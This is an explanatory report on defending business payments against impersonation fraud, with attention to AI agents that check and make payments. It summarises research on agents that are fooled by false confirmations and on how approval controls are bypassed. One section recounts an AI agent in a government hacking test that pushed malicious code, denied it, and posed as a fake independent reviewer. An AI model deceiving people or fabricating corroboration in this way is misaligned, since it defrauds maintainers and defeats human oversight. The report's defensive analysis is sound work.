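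Calling back does not help if the number comes from the criminal. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026), a paper on fraud that uses generative AI, therefore requires out-of-band verification, which means using a number or link that the company stored and confirmed beforehand rather than one supplied during the conversation. A criminal can easily plant a false number in an email signature, because few people compare the signature with the one in an earlier email.

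A stored phone number can be false too. Many companies let suppliers edit their own details in an online portal. An intruder with a supplier's password could change the phone number and then the bank account, and a careful clerk who later called the number on file would reach the intruder. The callback is not an independent check if the same login can edit both details. The company can reduce this risk by keeping old numbers and calling the one that was on file before the recent changes.

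A criminal may also control the channel used for confirmation. After a SIM swap, a callback to the correct number reaches the criminal. Within a company, email, chat and internet phone calls may all depend on one central login. A criminal who has taken over that login can also answer a chat message sent to confirm an email.

A callback can reach genuine staff at the right company and still fail if they confirm the request through a compromised email account. J.P. Morgan describes an employee who phones a supplier's accounting department about a change. The department emails its finance chief to check, and a criminal who controls the finance chief's mailbox approves the change.

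A cloned voice is much more useful to a criminal for calling the clerk, or for persuading the clerk to skip the callback, than for defeating a proper callback. In a callback, the clerk relies on having dialed the right number, not on recognizing whoever answers, so an imitation helps only if the criminal also controls the line. In AFP's *From BEC to Deepfakes, Payments Fraud Is Only Getting More Sophisticated* (2026), 6% of survey respondents reported a confirmed deepfake incident and 40% were unsure whether they had experienced one.

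The same article describes a company that, after a deepfaked payment request on the chat service Slack, made new suppliers confirm their bank details on a recorded video call. The recording is useful evidence if something goes wrong. But the call is weaker proof of identity than a callback, because the company has no earlier record of the supplier and the supplier chooses who appears on the screen. A company could instead get its first phone number for the supplier from a signed contract or from the manager who chose the supplier.

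Staff also skip the call. In another J.P. Morgan scenario, a junior employee bypasses the callback, and the company assumes that someone made it and so dismisses its bank's warning. A clerk may skip the call because the supplier changes banks every few years and the email looks normal, or because the chief executive wants the payment out by noon. At one company in the AFP survey, someone entered a criminal's bank details before the treasury department could confirm them. The software evidently did not block the change until then.

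### What changes when an agent does the checking

An AI agent could make the confirmations that staff skip. If a clerk spends 15 minutes on each callback, 1,000 changes a year take 250 hours, so a busy department is tempted to check only the large or odd ones. An agent can send 1,000 confirmation requests for very little money. It doesn't have to worry about annoying a superior, and it can treat the last request of the day the same as the first. Suppliers still have to spend time answering.

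These advantages depend on the agent making the callback and recognizing what counts as one. An impersonator can write that the supplier has already confirmed the change. In *The Follow-Up Effect*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how AI reviewers treat such claims. The reviewers decided on refunds, insurance claims and similar requests by comparing written criteria with a sheet of verified facts. In 130 of the requests, exactly one required item was missing, so the right decision was to refuse.

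Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, refused an insurance claim for lack of a receipt. The customer replied that a receipt was attached, although none was, and the model approved the claim because the customer had "now supplied a store receipt". When the same sentences arrived as a note with a fresh copy of the claim, the model refused the claim.

Yao and colleagues ran this test on four models, mostly with step-by-step reasoning both on and off. After a refusal, a message that falsely supplied the missing fact led the model to approve in 14% to 95% of cases, depending on the model and setting. A fifth model, GPT-6.1-Sol, approved none of its 108 cases. The models had no tools and could not ask for documents, so an agent that can look things up might do better. But a false "we spoke to your colleague yesterday" is the same kind of statement as the false receipt, and a company can't assume its model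 will treat it as unverified.

The evidence on urgency is mixed. In the same study, threats and emotional appeals raised wrong approvals by at most 3.1 percentage points. But the Varonis agent skipped its required identity check when "Dan" claimed there was an emergency. This may be because the reviewers only had to apply written criteria, whereas the email agent was trying to solve a colleague's problem, and the emergency made checking look like an obstacle.

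Agents can also lose track of what somebody has checked. *Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) tested a chain of models that summarized notes, stored them and then decided whether to allow an action. The original notes marked the authorization as unverified, but the models that shortened them for storage dropped this warning in 36% to 90% of cases. The deciding models then approved 57% to 81% of risky actions, compared with 5% or less when the warning was intact. These were small models, but any company that passes work from one agent to another could have the same problem.

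Contact details are another weak point because an agent looks for them in whatever it can read. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) found that an agent treated an address planted in its owner's profile as one the owner had already authorized, which is equivalent to trusting the edited directory. Checking more files may not help, because documents the agent can reach are not an independent channel. Wei and colleagues also found that whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 cross-checked suspicious material depended on the wording. *Agents of Chaos* suggests a partial fix for chat services, giving the agent its owner's permanent user ID as well as the display name, which anyone can copy.

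A company could tell the agent to disbelieve everything the requester writes. Yao and colleagues tried this, and approvals after a refusal fell to 5.2% or below for three of the four model families. In one setting, the agent still approved 45.3% when an earlier reply had promised to consider more information. The instruction also reduced approvals when a genuine confirmation arrived as a message in the conversation, from 97% to 75% for Haiku with reasoning turned on. A model has little basis for telling true confirmations from false ones when it reads both in the same place, so Yao and colleagues recommend adding new evidence to the verified record only after a system has confirmed it.

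### Taking the choice of contact away from the agent

Software enforces the callback if the payment system makes it and the agent can only request the change. The system takes the contact from the supplier's record as it stood before the request. It writes the question from the data it will act on, sends it, and receives the answer directly. The change stays pending until the answer arrives. The agent cannot enter another phone number, mark the change as already confirmed, or declare an emergency.

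*Approve What, Exactly?* (Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) explains why the channel and wording of an approval request both matter. If an agent asks for approval in a chat where it can also write, an attacker who controls the agent can supply the approval. If the request goes to a person's phone but shows the agent's description of the action, the person approves the description, and the agent may do something else. An approval therefore counts as a second factor only if a compromised agent cannot produce it and it states exactly what will happen.

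Their experiments also found limits. A separate device gave no measurable benefit over a confirmation window on the same computer, as long as the agent couldn't interfere with the window. Sending many requests still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time against a simulated human approver. Approval also cannot stop anything the company's policy already allows. If a system holds changes to existing suppliers but lets the agent create new ones, the agent could bypass the callback by setting up the same supplier again with the criminal's account.

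Suppliers may reasonably distrust an automated call about their bank details, since criminals make such calls too. The system can make the call safer by reading out the last digits of the new account and asking only for a yes or no, so the supplier doesn't have to disclose anything. A supplier who still has doubts should be able to hang up and call the customer back.

### A supplier's change of bank details

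Suppose a manufacturer pays Harlow Packaging $40,000 a month. An intruder has been reading the mailbox of Helen, who handles Harlow's accounts. The intruder replies from her real address to an email thread about the June invoice, says that Harlow has changed banks, and gives a new account number ending in 4417. The signature contains a new phone number.

Priya, a clerk, does not reply to the email or call the number in its signature. She calls Helen on the number that a colleague entered in the supplier record two years ago, and asks whether Harlow wants all future payments to go to the account ending 4417. Helen says it doesn't. The call takes five minutes and also alerts Harlow to the intruder. Priya could easily have made a mistake. She might have called the number in the signature, accepted a call from "Helen" that afternoon as confirmation, or changed the account first because the invoice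 was due and planned to phone on Monday.

Now an agent handles the inbox and has been told to confirm any change of bank details. It replies to the email and asks Helen to confirm. The intruder answers yes, and the agent updates the account. It also records that the supplier has confirmed, so anyone who reads the log later will see a completed check.

In the enforced version, the agent reads the same email and submits the new account number. The system marks the change as pending and calls the number on file to tell Helen that someone has asked to redirect Harlow's payments to an account ending 4417. She says no, so the system rejects the change and alerts a member of staff. If the intruder writes again to say that Helen approved everything this morning, or that she is on vacation and a colleague is available on another number, the agent may believe it, but the system still won't change the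 account without confirmation through the number on file.

If Harlow really has changed banks, Helen confirms it and the new account takes effect within minutes. A genuine change is harder to confirm if Helen has left the company and her number no longer works. The system cannot distinguish this from fraud, so it sends the request to an employee, who has to find another contact through the contract or the purchasing manager, not through the email. Harlow may get its money late as a result. A callback also can't stop fraud if the intruder has taken over Helen's phone as well as her mailbox, or if Helen is committing the fraud herself.

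## Two-person approval when one of the two is an AI

Whereas a callback checks a request with the real supplier, two-person approval requires a second employee to agree before the money moves. It applies separation of duties, the rule that whoever requests, enters or changes a record may not also approve it. In a finance department, Priya may enter a supplier's new account number, but the payment system won't use it until her colleague Sam approves the change under his own login. In IT, an administrator may request access to a sensitive server but may not approve the request.

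*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) traces the rule to accounting, and modern catalogs of security controls also include it. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gave computer designers a general version called separation of privilege. A lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one, because a different person, program or organization can hold each key, so no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. The paper's examples are bank safe-deposit boxes and a nuclear weapon that fires only when two people give the correct command.

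Two-person approval works better against a dishonest employee than against someone who deceives honest ones. A clerk who wants to pay an invented supplier has to find an accomplice, and most colleagues would refuse. An impersonator needs no accomplice, because both approvers can be honest and believe the same email. Software can require two separate logins, but each approval is still a judgment, and the second helps only if it is sometimes right when the first is wrong.

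### How often a false request fools both approvers

Suppose a false request fools each approver with probability *p*. If their errors are independent, it fools both with probability *p*². If their errors have correlation *r*, the probability is

*p*² + *r*·*p*(1 − *p*)

This follows from the definition of correlation. For two yes-or-no outcomes with the same probability *p*, *r* is the amount by which the chance of both happening exceeds *p*², divided by *p*(1 − *p*). When *r* is 1, the approvers always make the same mistake, and the formula gives *p*, the same as for a single approver.

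With *p* = 0.1, the results are:

| Correlation *r* | Chance of fooling both | False requests approved, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 28 |
| 0.4 | 4.6% | 46 |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 64 |
| 1 | 10% | 100 |

The numbers are illustrative, since a company seldom knows its own *p* or *r*, but the benefit of a second approver shrinks quickly as *r* rises. At *r* = 0.6, if the first approver believes the email, the second will believe it 64% of the time, compared with 10% if their errors were independent.

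### Two people

Two clerks differ in experience and in how well they know the supplier, which keeps *r* down, but their working habits can raise it. If Sam sees only the form that Priya filled in, he finds a familiar supplier and a real invoice, with no sign that the email was false. Each may also assume that the other does the checking. Rank can also raise *r*, as when managers told hesitant IRS staff to comply with the test calls.

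The tests of pretext calls recorded one employee at a time, so they didn't measure *r* for a pair of clerks. A company can still lower *r* by giving the second approver different evidence. If Sam makes the callback and ignores the email, the forgery that deceived Priya doesn't affect his decision. The impersonator then has to defeat the callback too, for example by taking control of the supplier's phone.

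### Two agents

A company could have one AI agent prepare payments and another review them. According to Jing, Microsoft's guidance for cloud customers mentions such a division in financial services. The value of this division depends on how often language models make the same errors.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas random guessing would have produced 33%. Models from the same company were more likely to make the same errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies, so a better model or a second brand may add less independence than the buyer expects.

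The 60% is how often two mistaken models pick the same wrong answer. It can't be used as *r* in the formula, because an approver who faces a false request can make only one mistake, which is to approve it. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured *r*, the correlation between two models' errors. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correlation averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. The highest was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from rival companies. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the pairs. If their errors were independent, fewer than one such pair would be expected.

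If each agent has a 10% chance of being fooled (*p* = 0.1), Kohli's average correlation gives a 4.5% chance of fooling both. People appear to be more independent than models. Across three sets of questions, Kohli estimates that ten human annotators were equivalent to four to six independent votes, while nine models were equivalent to little more than two. The human figure corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.08 to 0.17, although this estimate treats the annotators as interchangeable.

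None of these questions involved fraud, and developers have since released newer models, so the figures are only a rough guide to how two payment agents would behave. Kim's finding about accuracy gives no reason to expect better models to be more independent. Adding more agents may also help less than the correlation between pairs suggests. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) examined 67 models and found that, on open-ended questions, all of them failed together 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as pairwise correlation implied.

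Two copies of one model reading the same email are the extreme case. If the model always gives the same answer, *r* is 1 and the second copy adds expense but no protection. Real models' answers vary from run to run, but this helps little when the outcome depends mainly on the story, as it did in Nakash and colleagues' customer-service tests. A story that has fooled one copy will therefore probably fool the other. Companies that use the same model already share this weakness, and using two copies as approvers brings it into a single company's approval process.

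Adding a second agent may not add a second required approval. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes separation of authority, in which two parties must act together, from replication, in which either can act alone. In its banking example, a case handler can only request a payment, and a payment reviewer must approve it. Adding another handler who can pay directly would weaken the bank's protection. If an impersonator has a *p* = 0.1 chance of deceiving each handler and the errors are independent, an impersonator who can approach either of two handlers able to pay directly succeeds 19% of the time (1 − 0.9²), compared with 1% when both must agree.

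A company can't tell from the name of a setting which arrangement it has. Chen and colleagues found that the planning mode of OpenCode, a coding agent, restricted ordinary file editing but still let the agent make the same changes through other commands without anyone's approval. A company therefore has to check whether every way of making a payment requires approval.

Jing, citing an industry analysis, warns that agents may also route approvals through one another. To prevent this, the payment system could count approvals from agents that share an owner or a login as a single approval.

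Telling an agent to wait for approval is much weaker, because the agent is left to judge what counts as approval. Jing gave three models a written rule that required explicit approval before any dangerous operation, then had them decide on test cases. They permitted 78% of the dangerous operations. One model permitted all of them because it took the request "please execute this" as the approval.

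### A person who approves an agent's requests

Many agents pause before an important action and ask a person to approve it. People and models probably make different mistakes, so a person and an agent should be more independent of each other than two agents would be. The difficulty is approval fatigue, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve.

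Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those prompts are probably for safe commands, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

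An AI check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). It missed 116, and the testers caught only six of those, so 110 would have passed both. These counts give a correlation of only about 0.09 between the human and AI errors. The testers' errors were almost independent of the AI's, but the testers added very little because they approved nearly everything.

Anthropic was arguing for replacing the prompts with its automated check, and the testers had no project of their own at risk. A smaller experiment was less favorable to automation. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who decided on every action approved about 40% of those seven, and an automated reviewer let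 through about 46%, which is not a clear difference.

Another group in Yan's experiment set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action, and let through 60% of the unwanted actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 133 unwanted actions when the agent asked. A company that lets managers write their own approval rules could have the same problem, because the rules may only postpone decisions until the managers are busier.

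Frequent approval is also poor evidence that a person trusts the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that frequent approval may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver. Software that stops prompting users who have often approved before could give an agent standing permission just because its user was tired. Some users turn on automatic approval themselves, and this was part of the problem in 80 of the 290 reports that *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined. Without it, these users would have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session.

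People seem to pay more attention to requests that are rarer and broader. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they spot danger. Still, a finance manager who approves five changes of bank details a week is more likely to read them than one who also approves 500 routine steps.

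### What an approval request has to show

Even an attentive person can't judge a request that leaves out the relevant facts. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to reconcile invoices and send an auditor only the totals. A malicious instruction in a supplier's note leads it to copy the full invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks harmless.

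The researchers had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions about such requests, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four displays.

| What the approver saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
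| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The further benefit of stating the consequence is uncertain, because the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. Even with the best display, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, so a good display cannot replace a callback.

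Hossain and colleagues recommend showing the original instruction, the exact action, its combined consequence and the evidence for each statement. For the Harlow Packaging change, a useful request would include more than "Update supplier record?" It would quote the company's rule that a callback must precede any change of bank details. It would show the old and new account numbers and explain that all future payments, about $40,000 a month, will go to an account the company has never paid. It would also link to the email and the callback record, or state plainly that no callback record exists.

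As with an enforced callback, the payment system has to take these facts from its own records, not from the agent. The approval must also cover only the action shown on the screen. An early version of Jing's software checked the description of an approved action but not its content, so the content could change between approval and execution. The corrected version rechecks the exact content before running the action and accepts each approval only once.

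### False corroboration

Two approvals also give no more protection than one if the impersonator supplies one of them. In false corroboration, the same deceiver controls a second party who seems to confirm the request, as with the fake colleagues in Arup's video call. Only one real judgment then remains, so the impersonator's chance of success returns to at least *p*. It may be higher, because apparent support can make the request more believable, as it did for some agents in He and colleagues' tests.

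An AI agent did this to a real person in July 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published the first-hand account, *Incident Report* (2026), that August. During a hacking test, the agent, which ran on Anthropic's Mythos 5, tried to get malicious code into a public software project. Gooding (2026), drawing on the institute's technical report, explains in *UK Cyber Test* that the agent had mistakenly concluded that the project was connected to its task.

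The agent presented the code as a bug fix. An outside user tested it in an isolated environment and warned publicly that it contained malware. The agent denied this, then used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer who had found nothing wrong. According to a diagram of its reasoning from the technical report, reproduced in Willison (2026), the agent planned to post the second comment a few minutes after its own denial so that the two would not look coordinated. It then used the first account to thank the second for its "independent verification". The project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, refused the code.

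The test conditions were unusual because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and AISI can't yet say how far the agent understood that the people were real. The case shows that an agent can invent a supporting witness, but not how often agents do so in ordinary use. *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code* (Mitchell, 2026) calls it the first recorded deception of this severity outside a laboratory, whereas AISI claims only that it had not seen one before.

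Mitchell also quotes Zain Javed of the security company Citation Cyber, who advises companies to slow down when corroboration arrives together with a request. This is sensible, but it relies on the approver noticing, and honest colleagues also sometimes write to support a request. Software can apply a firmer rule, under which the company names its approvers in advance, each approves by logging in, and no message counts as an approval.

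The software project had part of this protection. The agent's second account could praise the code but not accept it, so the maintainer still had to accept the code before the malware could reach the project's users.

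## Payment limits, delays, payee checks and who bears the loss

When a false request gets past everyone who has to approve it, a company can still reduce the damage by capping and delaying payments, checking the name on the receiving account, restricting what the payer can do, alerting the real account holder and recalling the money.

Payment limits, delays and payee checks work for AI agents with almost no changes, because they do not depend on whether anyone believed the request. A payment system with a $10,000 limit blocks a $10,001 payment from a clerk or an agent, even if they believe the request is genuine. The main condition is that the agent cannot raise the limit, shorten the delay or dismiss the payee warning itself.

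### Spending limits

Suppose an impersonator makes 20 attempts on a company, asks for $200,000 each time, and has a 5% chance of success with each. The expected loss is 20 × 0.05 × $200,000, or $200,000. If the payment system caps each payment to a new account at $10,000, the expected loss falls to $10,000, even though each attempt still has a 5% chance of success.

The impersonator can get around this cap by splitting the request into smaller ones. Someone who has believed a story once may act on it again, as Arup's employee did by making 15 transfers. If the impersonator follows each success with 19 more requests for $10,000, and the clerk or agent pays them all, the expected loss is back to $200,000.

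The cap therefore has to be cumulative. If the company sends at most $10,000 in total to accounts that nobody has confirmed, that is the most it can lose to them, however many requests arrive. The 20 attempts then have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once, so the expected loss is about $6,400.

The total has to include payments to every unconfirmed account, since an impersonator can open several. It also has to include payments by every clerk and agent, because otherwise each additional copy of an agent would have its own limit. The period matters too, because a limit of $10,000 a day allows $300,000 in a 30-day month, and a real supplier may take weeks to ask about a missing payment.

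A cap this low would block Harlow Packaging's genuine monthly invoice of $40,000 if Harlow changed banks. The company could lift the cap for an account after confirming the account by callback. Small frauds would still get through, but the company would know the most they could cost.

### Holds and alerts

A hold keeps a payment to a new account pending for a set time, such as two business days. It helps only if someone learns of the fraud in that time, so it works best with an alert to the real account holder. In the Harlow case, the system could text Helen's number on file that payments will soon go to a new account. An email would be less useful, because the intruder in her mailbox could delete it. An alert is weaker than a callback, since the payment goes ahead if Helen doesn't respond, but it delays honest suppliers less when they are slow to answer.

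Banks also use the time to talk to the customer. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by the UK's Payment Systems Regulator, describes specialist teams that contact customers to interrupt a scam, a practice known as "breaking the spell". In an authorised push payment (APP) scam, a criminal deceives someone into sending money from their own account.

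Such conversations are one part of a payment hold, and that part may not work well with AI agents, because an agent asked whether it is sure may simply repeat the impersonator's story. The question should go to a person who has not taken part in the exchange with the impersonator and can check the request independently.

There is little evidence on how well payment holds work by themselves. One firm in the evaluation introduced holds along with new detection models, clearer name-check messages and more warnings, and reported losses about 50% below its forecast. That figure depends on the forecast's accuracy, and it doesn't show how much of the difference came from the holds.

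Much of the harm from payment holds falls on honest people with urgent payments. Suppose a company makes 600 payments a year to new accounts and one is fraudulent. A two-day hold gives the company a chance to stop the fraudulent payment, but it also delays 599 honest ones. Most of those delays do little harm, because invoices often allow 30 days. But a house buyer who misses a closing date, or a factory waiting for a spare part, could lose far more than two days' interest.

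Exempting urgent payments from the delay would defeat its purpose, since impersonators claim urgency. A safer exception is to release a payment early once someone has confirmed it through a contact already on file. A company can also confirm the accounts of emergency repair firms in advance. A genuine new supplier with no contact on file still has to wait.

### Matching the payee's name to the account

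Banks have traditionally sent transfers to the account number given, whatever name the payer enters. Britain's Confirmation of Payee service compares that name with the one on the receiving account before the money leaves. Public bodies that use the service get an instant result when they add a payee or change a payee's details, according to the Scottish Government's *ScotPayments Confirmation of Payee* (2025).

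The check works well against fraud that changes the payee's bank account. If the intruder tells an agent to pay Harlow Packaging at an account in the name of J. Smith, the bank reports a mismatch even though the email came from Helen's real address. It is less useful when the criminal controls an account in a matching name, as in the Google and Facebook fraud.

The service now covers over 99% of the firms that use Faster Payments, Britain's near-instant transfer system, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *Fraud prevention is key during International Fraud Awareness Week*. In 2021 the regulator concluded that the service had reduced accidental misdirected payments and prevented an even larger rise in scams, but would not be enough alone, Vixio reported. The effect on scams is harder to establish because they were still increasing, so the finding depends on an estimate of what would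 have happened without the check.

Australia introduced a similar service in July 2025. One bank reported that customers had abandoned more than 450,000 payments after a "no match" result, according to AP+'s *Banks hit major milestones as scam-fighting technology stops thousands of risky transfers* (2026). IT Brief Australia reported that customers also spent about three times as long on a "no match" result as on a match. People evidently notice the warning, but some of the abandoned payments must have involved typing errors or nicknames rather than fraud.

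Since October 2025, EU rules have required banks in the euro area to offer an equivalent called Verification of Payee. EU-wide results do not yet appear to have been published. RegTech Analyst's *Verification of Payee* relays a claim from the financial technology company Tietoevry Banking that name checks in the Netherlands cut "all-cause fraud" by 81% and misdirected payments by 67%. The 81% figure is hard to accept as it stands, because checking a payee's name does not prevent some kinds of fraud, such as the use of stolen cards.

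A name check does not always stop a fraudulent payment if the payer may continue after a warning. A criminal can tell a clerk to expect a mismatch because the supplier uses a parent company's account, and an agent might accept the same excuse. The company can remove the option to continue by having its payment system block every mismatched payment until a designated employee has investigated it. Some of these payments will be legitimate, because some honest suppliers trade under one name and bank under another.

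### Narrow permissions

An agent that pays regular suppliers doesn't need permission to add new ones. If it can pay only accounts on an approved list, an impersonator who persuades it to try another account gets nothing. *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026), an analysis by the British law firm Ashfords, argues that consent to an agent's payments should take the form of such limits. It suggests specifying approved payees, maximum amounts, how often the agent may pay, how long its authority lasts, and when it must ask for consent again.

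Payment companies are building similar restrictions into the credentials that agents use. According to *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, an analysis by the law firm FBT Gibbons, agents using a protocol from Stripe and OpenAI pay with a token that works only for one merchant and one total. The model never receives the customer's card details, so an impersonator cannot get them from it. Google's protocol requires signed records of both the user's instructions and the specific purchase.

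These tokens cannot correct a mistake the agent made before receiving the token. If manipulated web pages lead the agent to a fraudulent shop, a token limited to that shop still lets it pay the criminal. The list of acceptable payees has to come from a source the impersonator cannot influence, such as the company's confirmed supplier records.

The payment methods an agent is allowed to use also matter, because some payments are harder to recall than others. FBT Gibbons describes x402, a system from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase that lets agents pay in stablecoins, digital tokens usually tied to a currency such as the dollar. Payments settle instantly, and nobody has a right to reverse them. A company that relies on recalling payments should not let its agent use such a system for new payees.

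### Recalling the money

Recalling the transfer is the last chance to limit a loss. In the United States, the victim asks its own bank to recall the transfer and files a complaint with the FBI. The FBI then sends the transaction details to a contact at the receiving bank and asks it to freeze the account, according to the FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process*. If the money has already moved, the FBI can pass the request on to the next bank.

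The bureau's 58% success rate for 2025 combines domestic and international cases. Banks froze about $507 million in 3,574 domestic cases, or $142,000 per case, and $172 million in 326 international cases, or about $528,000 per case. A freeze does not guarantee a refund, because several victims may have claims on the same account.

An August 2025 case shows why the right contact matters. Home buyers sent more than $449,000 after receiving an email that impersonated their attorneys. The buyers told their bank, and the real attorneys tried to reach the receiving bank but could not. After the buyers filed a complaint, the FBI requested a freeze and learned that the full amount was still in the account and on hold.

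The British figures are much lower. Frontier Economics found that in the first year of the reimbursement rules, the banks and other firms that sent the payments recovered 16% of the value of reimbursable claims, and got back at least some of the money in 28% of claims. But the FBI counts money frozen in cases it chose to pursue, whereas the British figures cover money recovered across reimbursable claims in general, including those that victims reported late. The gap therefore does not mean that American banks are better at recovering money.

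An agent that pays quickly can make payments harder to recall. The FBI describes account takeovers in which 50 or more transfers go to different accounts at several banks at once, and a deceived agent could make a similar set of transfers in a few seconds. A hold gives the company time to cancel those payments before the money leaves and has to be recovered from other banks.

### Article 4A and the "commercially reasonable" procedure

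If the money can't be recovered, either the customer or a bank usually bears the loss. For business transfers in the United States, the main law is Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted in nearly identical form.

The New York State Senate's *Authorized and Verified Payment Orders* (2025) makes a payment order binding on a customer in two situations. The first is when the customer authorized the order or is bound by it under the law of agency, which determines when one party's acts bind another. This rule will normally cover a payment sent by a clerk who is allowed to make payments but was deceived by a false email, so the deception does not shift the loss to the bank.

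The second situation covers orders the customer did not authorize, such as one from a criminal who has stolen the clerk's login. The customer still bears the loss, as a general rule, if three conditions hold:

- the bank and customer agreed on a security procedure for checking payment orders
- the procedure was commercially reasonable
- the bank proves that it acted in good faith and followed both the procedure and any recorded restrictions the customer had placed on payments

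A judge decides whether a procedure is commercially reasonable by considering the customer's wishes, the size and frequency of its usual payments, the alternatives the bank offered, and the procedures similar banks and customers use. A customer who refuses a reasonable procedure and agrees in a record to be bound by a weaker one generally bears any resulting loss.

In *Choice Escrow and Land Title v. BancorpSouth Bank* (2014), criminals had used a Choice employee's stolen login to send $440,000 from the company's account to Cyprus. The bank had offered a setting that required a second user to approve each transfer, but Choice had declined it in writing. A federal appeals court ruled for the bank, leaving Choice with the loss, partly because it had declined that setting.

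### Philipp v Barclays and the British reimbursement rules

English law reached a similar result for a customer who is deceived into paying. The UK Supreme Court's *Philipp (Respondent) v Barclays Bank UK PLC (Appellant)* (2023), a summary of the judgment, gives the facts. In 2018, criminals persuaded Fiona Philipp and her husband to send £700,000 to accounts in the United Arab Emirates that the couple believed were safe. Barclays phoned Philipp before each of the two transfers, but the criminals had deceived her, and she confirmed both.

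Philipp argued that a bank must refuse an instruction if it has reasonable grounds to believe that someone is defrauding the customer. The court disagreed, holding that a bank's ordinary duty is to carry out a customer's clear instruction promptly, whether or not the payment is wise. It left open whether Barclays should have tried sooner to recall the money.

They distinguished earlier cases in which a customer's agent, such as a company director, gave the instruction. An agent's authority to make payments for a customer does not include authority to defraud that customer, so a bank with reasonable grounds to suspect such fraud must make inquiries before it pays.

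The court said that compensation for deceived customers was a question for regulators and Parliament, which had just legislated on it. Since October 2024, the sending bank has had to reimburse most eligible victims within five business days, up to £85,000 per claim, and the receiving bank pays half. The rules cover individuals, very small businesses and charities, but not a company the size of Arup. They also exclude international payments, so they would not have helped Philipp.

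The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that victims got back 89% of the value of reimbursable claims in the first quarter of 2026. Banks reimbursed a lower share of all APP losses, 65%, because that total includes losses the rules do not cover. The share was 54% before the rules.

The monthly value of scams over Faster Payments also fell, and was about 21% lower in the first year than in 2023, according to Frontier Economics. The five firms whose accounts had received the most fraud, relative to their size, cut that rate by 52% to 94%. Receiving banks previously had little financial reason to look for criminals among their own customers, and several firms said the new liability had led them to invest in better controls.

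This is decent evidence that whoever bears the loss will try harder to prevent it, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The rules applied to every firm at once, so there was no comparison group, and firms with unusually bad results in 2023 might have improved anyway. Some fraud probably moved elsewhere. Losses from international APP scams rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. The evaluation estimates the net benefit of the rules at £17 million to £29 million a year. That estimate falls to between −£4 million and £8 million after subtracting the whole £39 million increase, as if the rules had caused it, and adding an assumed £18 million reduction in scams that take longer to come to light.

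### When an AI agent gives the instruction

American lawyers mostly expect the existing rules to apply to disputes between a customer and a bank. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), another law firm's analysis, calls this question largely settled. A customer who gives login details to a third party, human or AI, is responsible for the resulting payments unless the bank knew that the customer had withdrawn permission or the bank failed to follow its own security procedure. Consumers are presumed responsible even if the agent does something they did not intend.

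FBT Gibbons is less sure about consumers. It agrees that a payment by an agent may count as authorized, but says banks have no clear guidance on how to classify a complaint that the agent exceeded its instructions. It considers this a gap in Regulation E, the main federal rule on consumers' electronic transfers, that no regulator has addressed.

Card payments give consumers more protection. Goodwin notes that a credit card customer can dispute a charge for goods that never arrived, and that the merchant usually bears the loss. A consumer whose agent buys from a fake shop may therefore get the money back without proving that the purchase was unauthorized.

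Card networks have begun to write rules for AI agents. As of April 2026, Visa's public rules required identity verification and a special token for agent purchases, while Mastercard's public transaction rules did not mention agents. Visa also requires companies that offer agent payments to register, verify the user's instruction, enforce limits that match it and keep records. Following these rules protects a company from network fines but not from a lawsuit by its own customer.

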